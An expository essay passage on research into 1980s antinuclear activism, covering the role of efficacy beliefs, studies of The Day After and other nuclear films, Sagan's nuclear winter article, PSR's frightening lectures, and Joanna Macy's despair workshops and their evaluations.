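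Other studies differ on whether activists expected war more than other people did. Fiske reports that Tyler and McGraw found that they did, as did Michael Milburn and Paul Watanabe, but her own study with Felicia Pratto and Mark Pavelchak did not find this. Activists might expect war more because they think about it so often, or they might feel safer because so many people are campaigning against it.

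### Vivid pictures of war

In the 1983 Pittsburgh survey by Fiske, Pratto and Pavelchak, most people pictured nuclear war vaguely, while activists gave more concrete and detailed answers, such as burning buildings, screaming people and miles of rubble. Milburn and Watanabe later suggested that both concrete and abstract images might be linked to action.

The issue was also more salient to activists, meaning that it came to mind more often. They thought about nuclear war for something like several minutes a day. That may not sound like much, but most people seldom thought about it. (Lytle and Karl, in *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, report the same of most Americans in two recent surveys with more than 1,500 respondents.)

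Fiske thinks that thinking frequently about nuclear war makes people's images of it more vivid, and that these images then motivate them. But activism could also produce the images. Nine of Darland's activists belonged to Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members showed films and gave talks about what nuclear war does to the human body. That work would almost certainly have given them detailed images, whatever first led them to join.

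### What kind of efficacy?

Sharon Wolf, Larry Gregory and Walter Stephan tested Rogers's protection motivation theory on people's intentions to take antinuclear action. According to Fiske, people were more likely to intend to act if they thought nuclear war was likely and would be severe, felt capable of political action, and thought such action worked. These are the four main beliefs in the 1983 version of the theory, so the study supports it, at least for intentions.

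Studies of what people had actually done gave less consistent results. Schatz (1991), in *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism*, reviewed these studies and found that the results depended a lot on what people were asked. The broadest questions, about whether people control what happens to them in life, were nearly useless for predicting activism. A review of 30 studies of political activism of all kinds found no relationship between feeling in control and activism in 19 of them, and in four, people who felt in control were *less* active.

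Questions about influence on government distinguished activists from non-activists better, though some antinuclear studies still found no difference. The most consistent results came from asking whether people could reduce the threat of nuclear war. Five studies found that people who believed this were more likely to be activists, two had mixed results and one found no relationship.

The social psychologist Janet Schofield took part in several of the studies with less clear results. She and Pavelchak found that activists thought about the issue often and had support from people close to them, but that nuclear efficacy was not significantly linked to activism. She and Fox found no link between activism and general political efficacy, while their results for nuclear efficacy varied with the measure of behavior.

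Schatz thought researchers had overlooked the difference between "people can" and "I can." He questioned 390 students at the University of Massachusetts about nuclear war, the environment or the university's budget. Some rated statements about whether action could make a difference, and others rated statements about whether they personally could. On a five-point scale, students agreed more that it was possible to influence the government (3.90) than that they could do so themselves (3.30).

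In the case of nuclear war, activism was most closely associated with people's belief that they could personally reduce the threat. Believing that someone could reduce it predicted activism no better than believing that someone could influence the government. This would make sense if people leave a task to others whenever they think others can do it.

But the belief is hard to defend as a calculation, since one member of a movement of a million barely changes the odds of war. Students who agreed with the statement may have been expressing a general readiness to act, or they may have meant that they could help as part of a group. In a 1990 study by Kanofsky, belief in one's own influence and belief in the influence of citizens working together predicted antinuclear activity about equally well (correlations of 0.31 and 0.29), and people who held one belief usually held the other. A correlation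 of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the differences in how active people were.

Schatz also had little activism to explain, since his students' average antinuclear score was 1.38 on a scale where 1 meant they had done nothing in six months. In a 1992 review, which Kause and colleagues count among the last major ones, Schatz and Fiske found that worry and expectations of war had peaked in the early 1980s and then declined.

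In a later study, *The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism*, Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue (2000) found no role for efficacy. They asked people about their antinuclear attitudes, their sense of efficacy and whether others would support their taking action, then gave them several opportunities to act. Only attitudes predicted what people intended and did, and attitudes toward a particular action predicted it better than attitudes toward nuclear weapons in general.

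In *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992) surveyed 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment. On both subjects, activists stood out in their sense of efficacy, how threatened they felt, how much they knew, how the people around them influenced them and whether they felt morally responsible, which can lead people to act even if they don't expect to succeed.

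In *The possibility of nuclear war*, a study of 116 adults, those who thought citizens could reduce the danger were more distressed about it, much like the worried but hopeful teenagers in California. People who trusted political leaders or distanced themselves from the subject were less distressed.

### From opposing the missiles to going to The Hague

The Dutch sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema divided the path to a protest into four steps: a person has to agree with the movement, hear from its recruiters, decide to go and then get there. In 1983 they used these steps to study people in a Dutch community before the large October demonstration in The Hague. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter, reports that 74 percent opposed the cruise missiles but only 4 percent went to the demonstration.

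Out of every 74 opponents, then, 70 stayed home. Turnout was about the same in the country as a whole.

A later study by the same researchers helps to show where the 70 dropped out. They questioned the same people months before they had a chance to sign the Dutch petition against the missiles, and again afterward. Their percentages work out as follows.

| Of every 100 people who at first intended to sign | |
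|---|---|
| Changed their minds over the following months | 18 |
| Still intended to sign but did not | 12 |
| Signed | 70 |

The great majority of opponents probably never decided to go to the demonstration. If most of the 70 opponents who missed it had intended to go, then at least 39 percent of the community would have intended to go, and about nine in ten of those people would have failed to turn up. Travelling to The Hague takes more effort than signing a petition, but a 90 percent failure rate is hard to believe when the rate for the petition was 30 percent.

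People who opposed the missiles could have stayed home for different reasons. To join the demonstration, they needed some contact with the movement, acquaintances who were going, and no illness or job in the way. They also had to believe that attending would do some good, even if only by adding to a crowd large enough to push the Dutch government to work against the arms race. Friends, relatives and neighbors had more influence on who intended to go than direct contact from a peace organization.

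Friends mattered for the petition too. Apart from weak commitment, people changed their minds mainly because they lacked support from those around them. People who still meant to sign but didn't tended to have no contact with anyone who had signed. Even some strongly committed people didn't sign.

Residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant gave similar reasons after the 1979 accident. Only 13 percent of those who agreed with a local protest group's goals took part in its activities. Among the rest, 26 percent said they had never heard of the group, 8 percent said nobody had invited them, and 18 percent said they were busy with their families or other personal matters. Another 5 percent gave political powerlessness as their reason, and 4 percent denied that the problem was serious.

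These answers count against the idea that despair keeps most sympathizers at home, but people do not always know why they did nothing, and someone who is numb may not realize it. It is also easier to tell an interviewer "I was busy" than "I couldn't bear to think about it." In addition, the residents were protesting against a damaged reactor nearby, which probably seemed easier to influence than the arms race.

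### Did efficacy come first?

*People's reactions to nuclear war*, a 1987 review by Fiske, suggests that efficacy (the belief that one can make a difference) and salience (how much the issue is on one's mind) may distinguish activists from inactive people and also help persuade inactive people to act. Efficacy and salience would help persuade people only if they cause activism, which is hard to establish because most of the studies questioned people just once.

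A woman might go to a rally because her sister asks her. She joins thousands of people who agree with her, hears a doctor describe radiation burns and goes home thinking that the government will have to listen. If a psychologist questioned her a month later, she would report a strong sense of efficacy, vivid images of war and frequent thoughts about it, though she might well have had none of these before her sister asked her to go.

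*Micromobilization* accepts that taking part can increase people's belief in what movements can achieve. Activists who have given up their time also have a motive to think the effort was worthwhile. Students may have justified their activism in this way when answering Schatz's questionnaire, because it asked both whether activities such as signing petitions worked and how often they did them. The link between belief in efficacy and activism was stronger for these questions than for more general ones.

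Schatz's comparisons for nuclear war are also uncertain because they used groups of only 32 to 34 students. If a group of 32 shows a correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.7, so a difference between two such groups may be due to chance.

Statistical models can't establish whether people felt powerful before they intended to act or only afterward. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, fitted a model in which denial and a sense of power over political events directly affected people's intentions to act. But a model in which intending to act makes people feel more powerful might fit the same answers.

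Studies that measure efficacy before people act are more useful because the act cannot have created the belief, though earlier activism might have. In a study Schatz cites, Lee and Schofield found that people who thought they could reduce the threat of nuclear war were more likely to later sign a disarmament petition. General political efficacy did not predict who signed. Fox-Cardamone and colleagues also measured efficacy before offering people chances to act, and found no such effect. There is too little evidence over time to conclude that efficacy leads people to march, and the study that found an effect looked at signing a petition.

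An experiment that raised some people's sense of efficacy would be a stronger test. Frantz and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with messages about climate change, but found it hard to change how threatened or effective people felt. When they succeeded, people's intentions did not reliably become stronger. A campaign can often give a stranger only a short message, which is a poor substitute for years in a church group or union.

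The Dutch petition study has better evidence about friends than these studies have about efficacy, because it recorded people's intentions before it found out who had signed. Those who dropped out had already said they would sign, so they presumably saw some point in it at the time. But the study did not assign supportive friends at random, and people tend to choose friends who share their politics. Still, a campaign can more easily ask its members to bring someone they know than make a stranger feel powerful.

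## The Day After and other tests of frightening films

Surveys that questioned activists only once could not show whether fear came before activism or after it. A better test is to show people something frightening and see how they change. On November 20, 1983, much of the United States watched *The Day After*, a television film on ABC about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. ABC had publicized the date well in advance, so researchers could question people before and after the broadcast. They produced scores of studies, which were the largest source of data for Fiske's review. Most were quasi-experiments, meaning they compared groups or times without assigning people at random.

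### The film

*The Day After* follows ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, a university town surrounded by missile silos. For the first hour, a farm family prepares for a wedding while news bulletins report a worsening crisis in Germany. American missiles then rise from the silos, and Soviet warheads arrive soon afterward. The attack sequence lasts about three minutes and shows people and animals burning. Radiation sickens most of the survivors. Squatters kill the farmer, and a dying doctor goes home to find his house in ruins. The film ends with a written statement that an actual attack would probably be worse and a hope that people and leaders will "find the means to avert the fateful day."

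The film doesn't suggest what those means might be. By Witte's model, a message so strong on threat and so weak on efficacy should make many viewers avoid the subject.

ABC called the film apolitical and cut a reference to the Pershing missiles from the script. But the film's writer, Edward Hume, had relied on antinuclear sources such as Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, and according to Overpeck, the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar." Most accounts put the audience at about 100 million, while *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million. By either figure, it was the largest audience a television film had ever drawn.

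### Recruits, panic or surrender

Antinuclear groups expected *The Day After* to bring them recruits. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," said Janet Michaud of the Committee against Nuclear War. The freeze campaign and its allies obtained advance copies and urged people to watch the film together in homes, churches and schools and discuss it afterward. One organization, Ground Zero, distributed 200,000 viewing guides, and ABC distributed half a million, according to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023). A coalition set up a telephone line, 800-NUCLEAR, that offered callers a kit with advice on writing to Congress and joining local groups. ABC refused to run the coalition's advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterward. Another group, the Day Before, planned public forums to release the political energy that it thought despair was holding back.

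Supporters of deterrence feared panic. William Rusher, the publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria." *The Apocalypse will be Televised* (Underwood, 2011) describes how the White House prepared to respond by repeating the case for deterrence, putting senior officials on television and, if necessary, red-baiting its critics.

People on both sides also worried that viewers would despair, but disagreed about what those viewers would do next. Activists feared that they would become apathetic and not join any movement. John Corry, the television critic of *The New York Times*, argued that hopeless people become passive and passive people want to throw down their weapons. If he was right, despair would help the freeze campaign. Diamond and Bachman's surveys of high school seniors fit the activists' view better, since the seniors who despaired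 were alienated from politics in general.

### The night of the broadcast

Before *The Day After* aired, psychiatric associations issued warnings, the Federal Emergency Management Agency added staff, and doctors from Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their schedules for the next day. Some viewers were badly shaken, and one in Houston said he had nearly passed out. But the phone lines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet. "We anticipated a panic," said an operator in the Washington area, who believed people had reacted thoughtfully.

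There was no wave of protest either. More than 500 people held a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, or roughly one for every 100,000 viewers, mostly in support of the film. Overpeck writes that the White House switchboard needed a day to tally its calls, but Fiske reports no flood of calls or mail to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers. People did contact antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information.

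Viewers who wanted to know what to do got little help from the panel discussion that followed. Its host, Ted Koppel, began by telling them to look out of the window and see that everything was still standing. He asked Secretary of State Shultz what citizens could do, and Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies. Koppel asked again, and Shultz avoided the question. Sagan said that an actual war would be far worse than the film. Former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger replied, "Are we to make policy by scaring ourselves to death?" When someone in the audience brought up the freeze, another person asked whether everything in the film could still happen under a freeze. It could, and Sagan called a freeze only an excellent first step. One student later told *The New York Times* that the panel had upset him more than the film because the experts could not agree.

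### What the studies found

The studies ranged from national polls to tests of a few dozen people. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households before and after the film. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey from the evening of the broadcast, and *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting* (Miller and Quarles, 1984) reports a smaller one in Knoxville, Tennessee. *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"* (Nelson and Slem, 1984) and *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) studied students. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) measured viewers' moods.

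| Study | People and timing | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Schofield and Pavelchak | Households, two weeks before and again after | More thought about nuclear war; less hope of surviving one; lower sense of efficacy; more intention to act |
| Adams | 510 people before the film and 418 after it, the same evening | No change in views on a freeze, on unilateral disarmament or on how likely or severe a war would be |
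| Miller and Quarles | 92 adults before, 232 after | Viewing led people to name nuclear issues as a main concern |
| Nelson and Slem | 370 students, 8 days before and 10 days after | Only viewers became more anxious; no change in views on arms control |
| Steyaert | 63 students before and after, plus 316 who had not seen the film | Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons |
| Daniel and colleagues | 37 viewers, just before, just after and 72 hours later | Anxiety, depression and hostility rose, then fell back |

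The clearest result across all the research is that people thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast, though this faded within several weeks. They also came to expect a worse aftermath, with less food and medical care, more disorder and fewer survivors. Young and politically inexperienced people were especially likely to say they had learned a lot.

But greater salience did not make people rank the issue higher. In Knoxville, watching the film made no difference to how people rated nuclear war relative to inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad.

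More than a dozen studies looked for changes in people's views on nuclear policy, and none found any. One reason is that about three quarters of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so support had little room to grow. Another, from Nelson and Slem, is that the film didn't deal with what the Soviet Union wanted or whether nuclear superiority mattered. In their survey, students' views on arms control depended partly on their beliefs about both. A viewer could see Kansas City destroyed and still conclude that the United States needed more missiles to prevent such an attack.

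A drama with the opposite politics did no better at changing viewers' minds. In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, a miniseries about a Soviet takeover of the United States. Adams polled its viewers before and after, according to a column from the think tank EPPC (1987). Both times, 15 percent thought the country spent too little on its armed forces.

The only statistically significant shift Adams found in 1983 was in Reagan's favor. Before the film, 47 percent of people declined to say whether Reagan or Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, and afterward 58 percent did. The film leaves open who started the war, so viewers may have been less ready to blame anyone. But people who answer the phone late on a Sunday evening may also differ from those who answer earlier.

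### Less efficacy, more intention to act

Fiske concluded in 1986 that the film had essentially no effect on political efficacy. Schofield and Pavelchak later found that people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war after the broadcast than before it, and described the overall reaction as depressive. Their result deserves more weight than the null result from the broadcast-night poll because they questioned the same people twice about their own political actions, which is a more sensitive test than comparing separate groups on the same evening. However, they had no control group isolated from the film and its publicity.

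Their respondents were also more likely to *intend* to do something against nuclear war, especially those who had watched the film. This does not fit Witte's model well, at least for people whose efficacy was low to begin with. It fits better with the additive rule in Rogers's experiment, in which a greater threat can outweigh a loss of efficacy. A simpler explanation is that many people were talking about nuclear war that month, and it was easy to say one planned to act.

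Since researchers saw many requests for information but no surge in protest, most of these intentions probably led to little action. The gap between intention and action was wide even in the Dutch petition study, where people only had to sign their names.

The film clearly upset people, at least briefly. Average anxiety among the viewers Daniel and colleagues tested rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80. Three days later, it was back near the starting level in the 19 people who returned the last questionnaire. The other 18 may have fared worse; one had written "drained" on a questionnaire and quit. The film depressed people more than a slaughterhouse documentary had in an earlier experiment, but it made them no more anxious than a film about woodworking shop accidents had. Daniel and colleagues suggest that viewers may have denied the larger danger, or that a saw accident seemed more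 likely to happen to them.

A quick recovery in mood does not rule out lasting despair about nuclear war. Fiske reports greater hopelessness about nuclear war after the broadcast, though the findings on emotions were uneven. None of these studies followed people long enough to tell whether the hopelessness lasted.

### People who had not watched

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found occurred in both viewers and non-viewers of the film. They attribute this to the publicity, since the controversy had filled newspapers and news programs for weeks. Two days after the broadcast, the West German parliament voted to accept the Pershing missiles, and the next day the Soviet Union walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. Those events may also have made people in both groups think more about nuclear war and feel less able to prevent it.

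Nelson and Slem, by contrast, found that only the students who watched the film became significantly more anxious and more convinced of the harm a war would do. The two results are compatible if the publicity made nearly everyone think about nuclear war while the images frightened mainly those who saw them.

Steyaert expected viewers to become less willing to try to stop nuclear war, because the film frightened them without offering a way out. Instead, viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while students who had not watched became more favorable toward nuclear war. Perhaps the public debate led the non-viewers to think about nuclear war without picturing its horrors. Most other studies found nothing similar, so the result may be a fluke.

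### Who chose to watch

People decided for themselves whether to watch, so simple comparisons of viewers and non-viewers are misleading. The Connecticut dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch, and that watching had no effect. Suppose 40 out of 100 people feel they can influence politics, 60 do not, and 30 from each group watch the film. Half of the viewers will then feel influential, compared with a quarter of the non-viewers, even if the film has changed nobody. A researcher who questioned people only afterward might conclude that the film had doubled the share who felt influential.

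Miller and Quarles found that viewers in Knoxville had discussed nuclear issues more than non-viewers, but mainly because people interested in the subject had chosen to watch.

Questioning the same people before and after the film reveals such differences in advance, but it still shows only how the film affected people who were willing to see it. Anyone who feared being overwhelmed could watch another channel, and experts had advised parents to keep young children away from the film. The calm on the hotlines is therefore weak evidence that the film would not have harmed the most vulnerable people. Research volunteers may be unusual too. More than half of Daniel and colleagues' 37 viewers came from a screening at a Unitarian church, and 13 said they were active in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war.

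Expectations may also have strengthened people's reactions. Theodore Cross and Leonard Saxe, who surveyed 435 people in the Boston area, suggested that the film affected many viewers deeply because they had expected it to.

### What an average can hide

With samples the size of Adams's, chance alone could produce a difference of six or seven percentage points. If the film had persuaded 5 percent of its audience, or four to five million people, the survey would probably not have detected the change. Even 1 percent of the audience would have been about as many people as the highest estimate for the New York rally of June 1982, and no ordinary poll could have detected a change that small.

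There probably weren't a million hidden recruits, since the freeze campaign was already losing momentum in 1983 and did not recover. But a few thousand new activists could easily have gone unnoticed, and they can do a lot for a movement that depends on volunteers.

An average can also stay the same when people's views shift in opposite directions. Fiske argues from other research that thinking about an issue tends to strengthen the views people already have. A public television program followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda, while the Bartons, who supported the freeze, called it a slap in the face to complacent people. If both families became more certain, their average opinion would not have changed. To test this, researchers would need to measure how strongly people held their views as well as which side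 they took.

Surveys of individuals are a poor measure of what organizations gained from the film. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programs and 100 radio programs around the time of the broadcast, and several new antinuclear groups formed because of the film. Polls also couldn't measure its effect on leaders. Craig credits the film with helping to change Reagan's policy, though Reagan's diary supports a smaller effect.

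### Other films about nuclear war

Researchers had tested the effects of a nuclear film before *The Day After*. In a study published in 1972, Donald Granberg and Norman Faye examined reactions to the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*. According to Fiske's summary, the film made people more anxious, more attentive to nuclear war and less eager to survive one, but did not change their views on nuclear policy.

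These results closely match those for *The Day After*. The documentary received far less publicity, which suggests that frightening images can have these effects without a national controversy. The match also makes it less likely that *The Day After* failed to change opinions only because it was fiction or because ABC had softened it.

Two British films were harsher. The BBC made *The War Game* in 1965 but kept it off television for twenty years because it considered the film too horrifying. In 1984 it showed *Threads*, which follows the survivors of an attack on Sheffield for more than a decade. There seem to be no comparable before-and-after studies of their audiences, so nobody knows whether a harsher film would have caused the shutdown that the simple version of Lifton's theory predicts.

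### The nuclear winter forecasts

On October 30, 1983, three weeks before *The Day After*, Sagan described an even worse prospect, nuclear winter, in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers and reached tens of millions of readers. He and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a large war could cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and lower temperatures on land to −25°C, killing crops and farm animals. Building a shelter at home or flying to New Zealand would not save anyone.

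Sagan tried to prevent denial by telling readers the subject horrified him too. In a box headed "Something You Can Do", readers were asked to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and *Parade* promised to deliver the letters. Powell thinks a remedy so small compared with the danger could have led readers to despair. At a scientific conference the next day, an Indonesian member of parliament told Sagan that all his country could do was pray and prepare for the worst. Sagan answered, without giving examples, that people could do much more than pray.

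Powell looked for wider effects by averaging the answers to 44 poll questions about whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. About 40 percent of Americans thought so in 1982, 39 percent in 1983 and 23 percent in 1991. Expectations of war therefore peaked before either the article or the film appeared.

This is some evidence against a surge in belief in doom, but the poll questions covered different periods, from the next few years to the indefinite future, and some of the 1983 polls took place before the autumn. The polls also measured how likely people thought a war was, whereas Sagan's forecast concerned how terrible it would be. He argued that leaders who understood nuclear winter would be less tempted to strike first, so a reader who believed him could reasonably have become more frightened of war while expecting it less. To find out whether the forecast caused despair, pollsters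 would have had to ask *Parade*'s readers whether they thought anyone could still prevent a war, and there is no sign that pollsters asked this.

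## Frightening lectures and despair workshops

Antinuclear organizers also tried to turn dread into action face to face. Unlike people who saw a film or read a magazine article at home, their audiences could ask questions and sign a petition on the spot. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) frightened audiences with a lecture about a nuclear attack on their own city. Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism, ran workshops in which people wept and shouted about the state of the world. Both methods won devoted followers, but nobody seems to have tested either in a controlled study.

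### The "bombing run"

The model for the lecture was a series of medical papers that PSR's founders published in 1962 on the consequences of a nuclear attack, using Boston as their example (Harvard Medicine, 2018). Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician, revived the group in 1978 and toured with a talk describing what a single warhead would do if it exploded where her listeners were sitting. The Harvard Crimson's *Panel Stresses Danger of Arms Race* reported that about 1,000 people filled a Harvard hall for a panel that included her. By the mid-1980s hundreds of other activists were giving versions of her talk every week, and insiders called it the "bombing run."

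Caldicott had practical reasons for this approach. According to Democracy Now!, most Americans at first told her it was better to be dead than red, so she began describing how they would die. A doctor could also talk about burns and radiation sickness without seeming to take sides. In the City Club of Cleveland's *The Medical Implications of Nuclear War* (1981), she asked her audience to treat nuclear weapons as a medical issue, not a political or economic one. She called the campaign "the ultimate in preventive medicine" in a Cold War interview republished by Synapse (2019), a San Francisco student newspaper.

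She also thought rational argument alone would fail. In *Stop the Nuclear Madness*, a speech to student nurses in Michigan, Caldicott (1986) said people who ignored the emotions behind the arms race would almost certainly let the world blow up. She told the nurses about a boy in Hiroshima who was reaching for a red dragonfly when the flash came and he disappeared.

Caldicott also encouraged the nurses, telling them that in a democracy they led the president and that "an aroused woman is unstoppable." But she said that any war would now lead to nuclear war, even though the Falklands War, one of her own examples, had not. Listeners who believed her would have to abolish war itself to be safe, a far more daunting task than winning a freeze.

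Frightening testimony was sometimes followed by action. In a letter from the time, Messinger (2020), then a member of the New York City Council, explains that the council voted in June 1982 to refuse all federal money for civil defense. It had just heard "terrifying" testimony from medical and government experts, which her office and the local PSR chapter then published to "educate and activate" the public. But unlike the council members, who could simply vote, most people who sat through a bombing run had no such direct way to act on what they heard.

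### The case against frightening people

By 1984 PSR's executive director, Jane Wales, thought the time for the talks known as "bombing runs" was past. Someone had interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" The communication researchers Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti tell this story in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), which argues that the talks numbed many of the people they were meant to rouse.

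Sandman and Valenti began by asking why most people did nothing. They ruled out apathy because polls showed that Americans knew the danger was serious, and terror because inactive adults admitted to little fear. They concluded that most people were psychically numb. In their view, the struggle not to feel an intolerable fear used up the energy people needed to act, and more horror would only make them struggle harder. A little numbness could be useful, though. Caldicott herself had said that most of the time she didn't think about nuclear war, and sewed and baked for her family instead.

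The experiments of the time gave them limited support. In 1953, ninth graders who heard a frightening lecture about neglecting their teeth followed its advice less than those who heard a mild one. But two reviews in the 1980s found that scarier messages generally worked better. Sandman and Valenti accept this but reply that the researchers had studied people who cared too little, such as students who had not had their tetanus shots. For ethical reasons, hardly anyone had tried to frighten people who were already very afraid. Some studies did find that anxious people responded at least as well to milder messages.

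They therefore call their main claim a "wager." They bet that a bombing run energizes the committed, wakes up the apathetic, and makes the terrified and the numb more numb. This would explain why so many activists praised the talk. Suppose 30 people in an audience of 500 join a peace group and 100 never want to hear about the bomb again. The group will hear thanks from the 30 who joined and no complaints from the 100, because they stay away.

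If most inactive people were inattentive rather than numb, by Sandman and Valenti's account a frightening talk would have helped them. The two thought apathy had been a reasonable explanation five years earlier, but that Reagan's rhetoric, the new missiles and the peace movement had since made apathy "virtually impossible." Yet Fiske's review of the surveys, from the same year, suggests that they dismissed apathy too soon.

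Sandman and Valenti wanted organizers to appeal to anger at those responsible for the arms race, love for the people it endangered, and hope that it could be stopped. They also wanted newcomers to start with a small, easy, public action that felt effective, such as wearing a button. They argued that people who have acted look for reasons to justify what they did, which may be why petition collectors found that people read the leaflets more readily after signing than before. Their evidence for these claims varied in quality.

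| Claim | Support they offered | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive people are numb | Lifton's theory; polls in which adults admitted little fear | Argument; the polls fit inattention just as well |
| Frightening talks deepen numbness | Organizers' anecdotes; experiments with anxious audiences | Mostly argument |
| Anger helps people act | A study of peace activists in the early 1960s | Data, but the activists were also afraid |
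| Love helps people act | An experiment in which threats to the family won more support for fallout shelters than threats to the individual | Data, but the successful messages were themselves frightening |
| Hope helps people act | Tyler and McGraw's comparison of activists with others; a review of fear experiments | The best supported, though mostly from health research |
| Small actions lead to larger ones | A well-tested theory of how people justify their behavior; petition collectors' experience | Plausible, but not tested on the peace movement |

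The studies on anger and love are poor reasons to give up fear, since fear was present in both. The advice about hope and first steps is much better, and it holds even if the theory of numbing is wrong, because inattentive people also need to hear what to do. The cited experiments suggest that specific instructions make a message more effective whether or not it is frightening. A speaker could therefore still have described a burning city, as long as the audience also got a specific way to act, such as a sign-up sheet.

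### Macy's theory of hidden grief

Frances Peavey, an activist who helped develop Macy's workshops, had warned organizers in 1981 against following a terrifying film with more horrifying facts, which she called "a violent act." But Peavey and Macy wanted people to express their fear, while Sandman and Valenti wanted to reduce it.

In *Joanna Macy*, a 1983 interview with Rowan, Macy traced her method to a train ride in Boston in 1977. She had spent the day at a symposium on threats to the planet, which ended with a film about baby seals. She already knew all the facts, but on the way home she suddenly felt their combined weight and wept. She did not want to burden the people she loved with her distress. When she told colleagues about it, they tried to cheer her up, and she resented being asked whether her real problem was her marriage.

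Macy's theory generalizes from this experience. It holds that people who realize what might happen to the world feel grief, fear and anger on behalf of others, but hide these feelings to protect their families or because they expect others to call them morbid. In an essay in Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, Macy argues that suppressing despair numbs the mind and makes people less able to take in information and respond to it. She thinks that if people express these feelings together, they learn that others share them and come to see their pain as proof that they care. In *Working through Environmental Despair*, Macy (2014) says this brings joy and "a new kind of power."

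Macy soon regretted the word "despair," because it implies a loss of hope. She preferred "pain for the world," which can exist alongside hope. Her theory is therefore not about nuclear despair in Diamond and Bachman's sense, though some people who came to her workshops may have felt it.

### Inside a workshop

Macy first tried the method over a year after the train ride, at a week-long seminar at the University of Notre Dame on threats to human survival. Before the scholars presented their papers, she asked them how the global crisis had affected them in the past year. By her account, they then talked morning, noon and night, and laughed a lot. She named the method after the "grief work" that bereaved people do.

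Workshops now last from an hour or two to a weekend. In *Alchemizing Sorrow Into Deep Determination*, Hamilton (2022) describes their four stages:

1. Participants begin with gratitude, so that they start from what they value.
2. They "honor" their pain for the world by expressing it in front of others.
3. They try to see the world with "new eyes," as something they belong to and can affect.
4. They "go forth," deciding what to do when they get home.

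The most dramatic exercise for the second stage is the Despair Ritual, which the psychologist Chellis Glendinning devised after the Three Mile Island accident. Macy and Brown (2014) give instructions for it in *Despair Ritual*. The guide marks out three circles, one inside another, and a quiet corner called the Sanctuary. Between 12 and 50 people start in the outer circle, where they vow to work for the healing of the world, sound a long "ah" together, and begin to walk.

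As they walk, participants report facts and feelings in a sentence or so, for example that the air is giving their daughter asthma. The others answer, "We hear you." Anyone who wants to do more than report can step into the middle circle to stamp, shout and pound cushions in anger or fear, or go to the pile of pillows in the center to cry. People move between the circles as they like and can rest in the Sanctuary. The guide tells them beforehand that nobody has to show any particular emotion.

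Macy and Brown write that the mood "virtually always" turns after an hour or so. Somebody mentions planting a garden, or neighbors who are setting up a cooperative, and people in the center may begin to hum or sing. The guide closes the ritual and lets people rest together before they discuss it in small groups. Macy and Brown advise against ending the day with the ritual, because people need time to recover.

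The freeze campaign gave its recruits one clear demand, while the ritual leaves participants to choose their own goals. A goal such as planting a garden will not prevent a nuclear war, but the freedom to choose made the ritual easy to adapt to other causes.

### From Interhelp to climate groups

The workshops spread through Interhelp, a loose network of the people who led them, and through a handbook of about 47 exercises that Macy published in 1983. By then, according to the Work That Reconnects' *From Despair to Empowerment*, the method was reaching Europe, Australia and Japan. In 1985 Macy and the Australian activist John Seed created a version for rainforest campaigners. In the late 1990s, the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Apocalyptic expectations about nuclear war* recommended similar steps for people who feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

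The method has been called the Work That Reconnects since 1998. In 2012 Macy and Chris Johnstone published a version for book groups, *Active Hope*. Climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion now use the workshops.

### What the evaluations found

There appears to be no controlled trial of Macy's workshops, from the 1980s or since. Most of the earlier evaluations came from workshop leaders. These evaluations found that participants felt more connected to others and more committed to acting, and that these benefits were most common among people who were already active.

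The most detailed recent study, by Hamilton, is based on long interviews with 17 people in Britain in 2017 and 2018. Thirteen had attended Macy's workshops or *Active Hope* groups, and four had taken a one-day course on climate change at work. Hamilton contacted them again about a year later, and nine replied. One workshop participant, Nic, had broken down in tears over the loss of species and came away with "passion and deep determination." Another, Evie, became a vegetarian and avoided flying. But people who did not keep up some practice of reflecting on their emotions tended to become ambivalent again.

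Workshop leaders had forwarded Hamilton's invitations, and people who disliked a workshop would have had little reason to accept. The four who took the course at work are a useful comparison because they had not gone looking for emotional help. Their course acknowledged feelings but did not dwell on them. One of the four, Sally, still cut her carbon footprint, and she later joined Extinction Rebellion because her employer had not followed up on the course. Four people prove little, but Sally evidently did not need emotional exercises such as pounding a cushion before she could act.

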